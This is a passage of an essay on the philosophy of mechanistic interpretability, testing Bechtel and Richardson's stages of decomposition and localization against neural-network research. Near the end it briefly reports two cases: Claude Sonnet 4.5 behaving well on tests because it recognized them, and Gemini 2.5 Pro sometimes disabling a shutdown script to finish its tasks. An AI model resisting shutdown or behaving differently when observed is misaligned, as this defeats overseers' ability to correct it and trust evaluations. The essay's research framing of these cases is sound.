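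Bechtel associates integrated systems with feedback, which lets a system regulate its own activity as conditions change. By that standard, a forward pass is not an integrated system, however much its layers compensate for one another. McGrath and colleagues describe the late MLPs as having a "negative-feedback/erasure effect", but these MLPs lack the feedback loop of Watt's governor, in which the arms close the valve, the engine slows, and the slower engine moves the arms back. A late MLP can reduce what an earlier layer has added to the residual stream, but it can't make that layer add less.

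One objection is that depth can substitute for feedback. A network with a loop that runs for ten steps does the same computation as a stack of ten identical layers, so a transformer can imitate any loop short enough to fit within its depth. Gurnee and colleagues make this point, as do Dehaene and Naccache. But the layers of an ordinary transformer have different weights. If part A acts on part B and B then acts on A, the unrolled version has A in one layer, B in the next and a second copy of A after that. Unless researchers can show that a later layer repeats an earlier one's operation, they have found a sequence of different parts rather than a loop.

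A looser standard would drop feedback and require only that the parts' roles depend on one another. Bechtel gives this some support in a later work, *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, where he argues that what a brain region does varies substantially with its interactions with other regions, and that we should describe both parts and operations by their place in a network. How much layer 18 matters to an answer does depend on how layer 20 responds.

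Every later part of a feedforward network responds to earlier ones, so if any response counted, even the simplest chain would be an integrated system, and the second and third stages would be indistinguishable. A stricter criterion would count only cases in which one part changes how others affect each other. The S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small meet this criterion because they change which name the Name Movers copy. Layer 20 might meet it too, but McGrath and colleagues did not examine what its heads had responded to.

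The system can also be defined more broadly, to include the tokens a model writes and reads back. When a model reads back a token it has written, the results of its last layer reach its first layer, and through it all the others, which is feedback in the ordinary sense. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing and rereading tokens may be one way a model uses its workspace, and Dehaene and Naccache likewise describe it as a dynamic loop.

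An experiment with mathematics problems gives some evidence that the model uses this loop in its reasoning. Removing J-space contents harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this to mean that the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. However, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token fed back can convey at most about 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers in the residual stream. Later positions can also attend to earlier activations, but that information still moves only upwards through the layers.

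The model together with the text it generates is thus the best candidate for an integrated system in Bechtel's sense. A single forward pass falls between complex localization and integration, because its parts' contributions depend heavily on one another but a later part can't change what an earlier one does. The Hydra experiments and many of the workspace experiments concern single next-token predictions. Neither study traces step by step how results the model has already written change its later processing, so the evidence for integration is weakest for the model and its text together.

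### Strong interaction without holism

Neither finding implies that localization has failed. It would fail if holism were true, that is, if every component contributed to everything the system does. Bechtel contrasts the search for localized operations with Karl Lashley's principle of mass action, which came from brain research in the first half of the twentieth century. Lashley thought that outside the primary sensory and motor areas, an animal's performance declined in proportion to how much cortex it had lost, regardless of which part was missing.

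This gives a way to test for holism in a network. If holism were true, removing equal amounts from different places should do similar damage. Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison for the attention heads that relay J-space contents. They added a concept to the model's activations while it processed a question, then asked whether it had noticed an injected thought. The model reported the concept 54% of the time. Ablating the relaying heads lowered this to 9%, but ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower it. On ordinary text, ablating the relaying heads changed the model's preferred next word at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

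The J-space directions also function differently at different depths. In an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe, the model read a passage that implied a concept such as France without naming it, then had to name the concept or avoid naming it. Ablating the concept in the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say it under both instructions. Ablating it in the earlier workspace layers barely affected naming, but made the model fail to avoid the word about five times as often. A shared representation can thus contribute to different subtasks, and researchers can identify the layers where each subtask depends on it.

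The late MLPs that lower the score of the favoured token are harder to explain by localization. McGrath and colleagues warn that these MLPs may have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt, because they respond to what the model has already computed. A researcher who looked for the words or topics that activate them would probably misdescribe them. Their task can still be described in a sentence, but the description has to include what the other layers have done.

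## What the cases show about the order of the stages

The retracing reading predicts that explanations move in one direction, from whole capacities in single parts to many parts that depend on one another. The restoration reading predicts a cycle of simple claims about one kind of part after another. In order of first publication, the cases run as follows:

| Date | Case | Parts | Task assigned | Organization | What failed | What changed next |
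|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sentiment neuron | One unit | Judging sentiment | None | Other units held the same information | A direction replaced the unit |
| 2020–21 | Curve circuit | Neurons | Detecting edges, lines or curves | Sequence of layers | Many other neurons had several meanings | Directions became the proposed parts |
| Feb 2022 | Factual recall | Middle MLPs at one position | Storing and recalling facts | One site, with attention copying the result | Edits worked where the trace was weak | Three steps in sequence (2023) |
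| Sept 2022 to 2024 | Superposition and sparse autoencoders | Directions | Representing one concept each | Little at first | Dictionaries split features and disagreed about them | Transcoders and parts in the weights |
| Nov 2022 | Indirect objects | Attention heads | Detecting, suppressing and copying names | Sequence, with backup and opposing heads | The circuit missed most of the model's errors | More heads at more positions (2026) |
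| 2023 | Self-repair | Whole layers | Contributing to the next token | Later layers compensate for earlier ones | Ablation understated what a layer does | Separate measures of direct and total effects |
| Jan 2025 to 2026 | Parts in the weights | Components of weight matrices | Small operations needed on some inputs | Mostly unexplained | Two methods disagreed about one small network | Stricter tests during training |
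| Mar 2025 | Attribution graphs | Transcoder features | Steps towards one answer | Parallel routes running forward | Frozen attention hid part of the mechanism | Graphs that include attention |
| 2025 | Sparse training | Neurons and channels of a new model | Steps in a simple coding task | Short sequences | Ordinary models may work differently | Bridges to ordinary models |
| 2026 | Shared workspace | Directions for words | Making a concept available to many operations | Many components use the same directions | Nobody has found the separate processors | Nothing yet |

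### Where the order breaks down

Across the field as a whole, the stages did not occur in order. Researchers described the curve circuit, in which many neurons share the computation, almost two years before others attributed factual recall to one kind of component at one position. In 2024, after several years of research on circuits, Anthropic's researchers linked the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge to one direction in a model's activations. In 2026, other researchers were still looking for the region of a network responsible for a whole capacity, such as judging whether the model can answer a question.

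Some stages also appeared at the same time. The paper on indirect objects described both a chain of heads and a set of backup heads whose contribution depends on what other heads have done. The self-repair study reported strong dependence between layers two years before the attribution graphs, which show computation moving forward along parallel paths.

This disorder is weaker evidence against the retracing reading than it seems. The chemists who studied fermentation were all trying to explain one process, whereas interpretability researchers study many capacities in many models. A group that takes up a new capacity may well start with a crude claim about it, whatever others have learned about other capacities. So the stages are more likely to appear in the history of one capacity, or of one kind of part, than in the history of the field.

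### The case for each reading

Factual recall is the best evidence for the retracing reading. Researchers began with one site, found within fourteen months that recall takes several steps, and later found that attention stores some of the facts. The MLPs at the subject's last token still had a role, but a smaller one, much as Buchner's zymase turned out to be one ingredient among several. Research on indirect object identification began at the second stage and moved in the same direction. By 2026, researchers had found that the heads that suppress the repeated name also respond to the object being given, which made the heads' task harder to describe on its own than it had been in 2022.

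Parts studied in earlier work also still appear in later work, as the retracing reading predicts. Gorton's sparse autoencoder recovered the known curve neurons, and Anthropic's researchers returned to whole attention heads after building graphs out of features.

The retracing reading is weakest at the third stage. The best evidence that parts of a model depend on one another comes from ablating heads and layers, and few researchers have used that dependence to explain how a model does a particular task. Research on sentiment hardly fits the reading, because nine years after the original claim researchers were still mostly asking which single direction carries sentiment.

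The restoration reading explains the sentiment research much better, because researchers made almost the same claim again about a new part of the model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model and for the property it stands for. Philosophers call the internal thing a vehicle and the property its content. Here the content, sentiment, stayed the same while the vehicle changed from a neuron to a direction.

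At least one group changed which parts it studied with this hope in mind. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recalls in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it took up sparse autoencoders because they might lead to an interpretable representation of any activation. If they had, researchers could have gone back to reading a network part by part, as they had once tried to do with neurons. But the old problem returned in a new form, because what an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary stood for depended on how the researchers had set up the dictionary.

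But not every switch to a new kind of part followed a failure. Wang and colleagues chose attention heads because their task required moving information between positions, and their choice did not depend on anyone giving up on neurons first. Research on autoencoder features also did not end in simple claims, although the restoration reading predicts that research on each new kind of part will. Within about a year of the first large dictionaries for language models, researchers were tracing how one feature leads to another.

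### New parts between rounds of localization

The two readings fit together if researchers choose new parts between rounds of localization and then go through some of the stages again with those parts. Sorting the cases by kind of part makes these rounds easier to see:

| Kind of part | One part with one task | Several parts in sequence | Parts that change one another's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Sentiment, 2017 | Curve circuit, 2020 | Neurons that cancel interference in a toy model, 2022 |
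| Attention heads | No case | Indirect objects, 2022 | Suppressing and backup heads, 2022 |
| Activation features | Arabic script, 2023; Golden Gate Bridge, 2024 | Attribution graphs, March 2025 | Attention added to the graphs, July 2025 |
| Parts of the weights | Toy models, 2025 | No case | Query and key parts that detect a phrase together, 2026 |

Apart from the gaps, the stages in each row occur in order from left to right. Research on features went from single concepts to interactions in attention in about two years, while research on neurons took about five to make similar progress. Researchers presumably moved faster the second time because they already knew what a circuit was and how to test one. Studying a new kind of part therefore did not return the field to where it had been in 2017.

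This combined reading fits the cases better than either of the others, but almost any history with several kinds of parts and some multi-part explanations would fit it. It would be contradicted if researchers made only single-part claims about some kind of part for many years, and sentiment directions come close to that. The workspace study is also hard to fit to this reading, because the organization came before the parts. Gurnee and colleagues took a form of organization from psychology and then looked for directions that matched it.

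The findings in the right-hand column are also the least secure. Most concern one pair of parts, a few attention heads or a toy network, and none is as complete as the late-1930s account of fermentation.

### Telling progress from rescue

One could object that the restoration reading only describes good scientific practice. Bechtel and Richardson expected researchers to revise their lists of parts. *Discovering Complexity* identifies "choice points" at which scientists must decide how to continue, and shows that different choices lead to different explanatory models. Switching from neurons to directions would be one such choice, and switching from methylglyoxal to compounds that carry phosphate was another.

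The objection is right that researchers did nothing wrong merely by changing parts. The restoration reading becomes a criticism only if they chose the new parts in a way that guaranteed that localization would seem to work. Whether they did depends on how they tested each kind of part.

Parts are more credible when independent methods find them. Olah's group identified the curve neurons by looking at images and confirmed them through the weights, and Gorton found several of them again with a method that used no prior knowledge about neurons. Sparse autoencoders generally do worse on this test, since two trained on the same activations from different random starts find only some of the same features. In fermentation, chemists had isolated ATP before Meyerhof and Lohmann identified its role in the pathway.

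A new kind of part should also lead to predictions that researchers would not have made without it. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 turned up in journal references, where nobody had been looking for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit in a sparse model that the model would close too few brackets on long lists, and it did. DeepMind's team predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, because people could interpret it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this seems to have been mostly false.

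Finally, it has to be possible for the search to fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field as producing explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable, but a definition cannot make a particular study falsifiable. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Accuracy improved, but the team could not say how small the error had to be for the dictionary to count as a good description, or how large for it to count as a bad one. Parameter decomposition had a clearer way to fail. It could have used every component the researchers allowed, as transcoders did, but it settled on about the same number each time.

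By these standards, the curve neurons and the addition features are progress. Many individual entries in sparse autoencoder dictionaries also meet them, but the claim that a dictionary lists the network's own parts has failed several tests. Defenders of that claim have usually responded that they expect a larger or better dictionary to succeed.

### Many explanations for one small network

All these tests rely on the assumption that a wrong explanation will eventually fail one of them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests can single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

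A network can compute this function from simpler steps in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it can check whether the first is 1 without the second, check whether the second is 1 without the first, and accept either case. A mechanistic explanation should show which method the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. The first looks for the circuit and then interprets it:

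1. They ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network, with all other neurons and connections removed. Of these circuits, 85 computed the function perfectly.
2. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to describe every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. They found about 536 descriptions per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

The same neuron can be described in several ways. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only activations above 1.5. Either description is acceptable as long as the later neurons can be described to match. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from treating neurons with graded activations as gates that are either on or off.

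The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues gave an intermediate step of the algorithm the value it would have had for a different input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same answer. They tested only two algorithms, but 159 ways of matching them to the neurons passed every time, including at least one for each algorithm. This demanding causal test, similar in spirit to replacing "Texas" with "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, therefore did not show which algorithm the network used.

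Larger networks made the problem worse. As the size of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had just one interpreted circuit. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

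These numbers overstate the difficulty for research on language models in some respects. Many of the 85 circuits may overlap heavily, with a larger one containing a smaller one plus neurons that make no difference. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs, so few tests can rule out a wrong explanation. When the researchers trained one network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, up to four functions. A language model has to do far more with one set of weights, which may reduce the number further, but it is also far larger, which may increase it. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

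Stricter tests would exclude some of the candidate explanations. Running a circuit alone shows that it is sufficient, but not that the rest of the network does nothing. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should have to give causal grounds for whatever an explanation leaves out. Wang and colleagues' completeness test and the random weakening of unused components in parameter decomposition are both steps toward this. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation because it has one more neuron.

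This result is a problem for the restoration reading. If a network of seven neurons has thousands of acceptable explanations, a researcher who switches to a new kind of part can expect to find some localization that passes the usual tests, so passing them is weak evidence that the new parts are the right ones. The retracing reading has a similar problem, because whether a network looks like a chain or an integrated system may depend on which acceptable explanation someone happened to find first.

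### What philosophers make of decomposition

Rabiza applied decomposition and localization to neural networks with few reservations, as did Kästner and Crook in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, using coordinated methods to find out how the whole system is organized. Their main example is the curve circuit. They especially value the hand-built detectors as a "recomposition" that tests whether the researchers had taken the system apart correctly.

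Rabiza goes further and concludes from the rebuilt detectors that the decomposition was accurate. This is hard to accept, because Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one network that gave the same outputs but had different parts.

Kästner and Crook also give reasons to expect more success with networks than with brains. Researchers know every weight, and they can perform any experiment with complete precision. Such access would have made Harden and Young's work much easier. But Méloux and colleagues had the same access to their small network and could check every circuit in it, so missing data did not cause the ambiguity they found. Better access helps researchers only if they also have a criterion for choosing between explanations that fit all the data.

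Williams and colleagues argue that researchers don't need to choose one decomposition of a network. They criticize the search for a single true one, which they see reflected in phrases such as "ground truth" features. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real level. In the same way, one decomposition might be best for controlling a network's output and another for detecting deception. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only for those who assume there is one correct set of features.

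This answer works well for some of the cases. An entry for San Francisco and eleven more specific entries can both be useful, at different levels of detail. The answer works less well for absorption, where an entry for words that begin with "e" does not activate on "elephant" and so is misleading at any level. Méloux and colleagues also designed their experiment to exclude this answer. They kept the purpose and level of the explanation fixed, so their competing explanations make different claims about the same neurons.

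Silberstein and Chemero question the procedure itself. They take mechanistic explanation to consist of decomposition and localization, and conclude that where these fail, philosophers must either stretch the idea of a mechanism or admit counterexamples. A follow-up to their article argues that if mechanists require both decomposition and localization, their philosophy is often false of complex biological systems, but if they relax the requirement, "mechanism" may become too broad to exclude anything.

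Interpretability has not clearly faced the first half of the dilemma, because ablations show that the parts of a language model differ in what they contribute. The second half is more relevant, because researchers have accepted many kinds of parts, from neurons to pieces of weight matrices.

Burnston (2019), in *Getting over Atomism*, defends decomposition against Silberstein and Chemero by distinguishing two versions of it. Atomism holds that one can say what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and that explanations should build up from these separate functions. Burnston agrees that complex systems refute atomism, but argues that a weaker version, which he calls contextualism, still holds. Contextualism allows a part's function to change with its context, as long as one can say what the part does within a given context and different parts change in different ways.

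Burnston's example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long described as processing motion. About 94% of its cells also respond to depth, and they can do so when nothing is moving. Burnston argues that no single description covers both functions and still distinguishes MT from its neighbours. One also cannot divide the area into motion cells and depth cells, because the same cells do both.

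Interpretability researchers faced a similar choice with neuron 55 in InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars. A contextualist could have kept the neuron and described what it does in each kind of picture. The researchers instead looked for smaller parts with one task each, which is close to what Burnston means by atomism. They had an option that he thinks is unavailable for MT, because features carried by the same neurons may still lie along different directions. That is a good reason to try directions first, but it doesn't guarantee that each direction has only one task.

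Contextualism describes several of the later cases better than atomism does. The "6 + 9" feature performs one operation, but whether its result is the last digit of a sum or of a year depends on the rest of the text. A backup head may copy names in every context, but its importance depends on the other heads. However, contextualism risks letting researchers protect any claim by adding another context. Burnston answers that a good description must also specify which changes do not affect the function. For example, MT represents depth whether or not an object is moving, a claim that an experiment could have refuted.

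Bechtel and Richardson's heuristics are thus familiar in the philosophy of interpretability, but neither these philosophers nor Seet and colleagues, who cite the book in their proposal for new hardware, sort the field's history into the three stages. The retracing and restoration readings therefore cannot be credited to any of them.

### Giving up on a full decomposition

A researcher whose localizations keep failing can also stop trying to divide the whole network into parts. Google DeepMind's team announced in late 2025 that it had done so. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's move from complete reverse-engineering to problems where it can check its progress with current models. The team now chooses a measurable task that stands in for a longer-term safety goal and tries the simplest methods first.

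When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model was behaving well in these tests because it had become better at recognizing them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

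In an example from the team's own work, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers explained this behaviour without examining the model's internals. They read its written reasoning and concluded that its instructions were confusing. Once they told it that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied.

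The work on Sonnet 4.5 is a deliberate return to the first stage in Bechtel and Richardson's terms. It links the model's awareness of being tested to one direction without examining how the model arrives at that awareness. This link may be enough for controlling the model, but it is weak evidence about where the capacity lies, for the same reason that a successful edit is weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

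*Discovering Complexity* covers scientists who give up on explaining systems by their parts. Its table of contents on AbeBooks lists a chapter called "The Rejection of Mechanism", which discusses the vitalists' opposition to mechanistic physiology and ends with a section called "Settling for Descriptions". DeepMind's team rejects much less than the vitalists did. It still uses autoencoders to discover things that nobody thought to look for, and it does not rule out that more ambitious work will succeed with time. Its argument is about the best use of researchers' effort, so its change of approach is not evidence that networks lack separable parts.

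Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the sparse models, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to finding a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also argues that knowing why a safety method works gives some warning of when it will fail, which matters if future systems are very different from current ones.

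Gao's evidence of progress is that circuits have become simpler. The indirect-object circuit needed more than two dozen heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. The sparse models do tasks that he considers roughly as complex with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their circuits pass a somewhat stricter ablation test. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven because his group trained new models instead of explaining an existing one. Simplifying the explanation by changing the system runs against the retracing reading, on which explanations should come to depend more on how the parts fit together.

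One commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could fully understand an ordinary model this way, because being sure of an answer about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. The commenter wrote that self-repair and negative heads make this hard in practice as well as in theory. Discovering that the parts involved in fermentation depended on each other led chemists to a better explanation. The same kind of discovery in mechanistic interpretability has led some researchers to expect less of explanation, although others have begun to describe how the parts interact.

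Another commenter asked whether each small region of a model's possible inputs might have its own mechanistic explanation, even if no single explanation covers them all. Attribution graphs already look somewhat like this, since each applies to one prompt. Burnston could count such a model as decomposable if researchers can say where one context ends and the next begins. Gao's goal of full understanding would then be much harder to reach.

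*Scalable End to End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, proposes automating the search. Researchers would train an AI assistant to predict a model's behavior from its activations, with the information passing through a short list of concepts that people can read. Sparse features are useful here because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. The assistant's predictions can be clearly shown to be wrong, unlike many autoencoder results. But accurate predictions would show only that the list contains useful information about the model. Researchers would still need to test separately whether the listed concepts match parts of the model.
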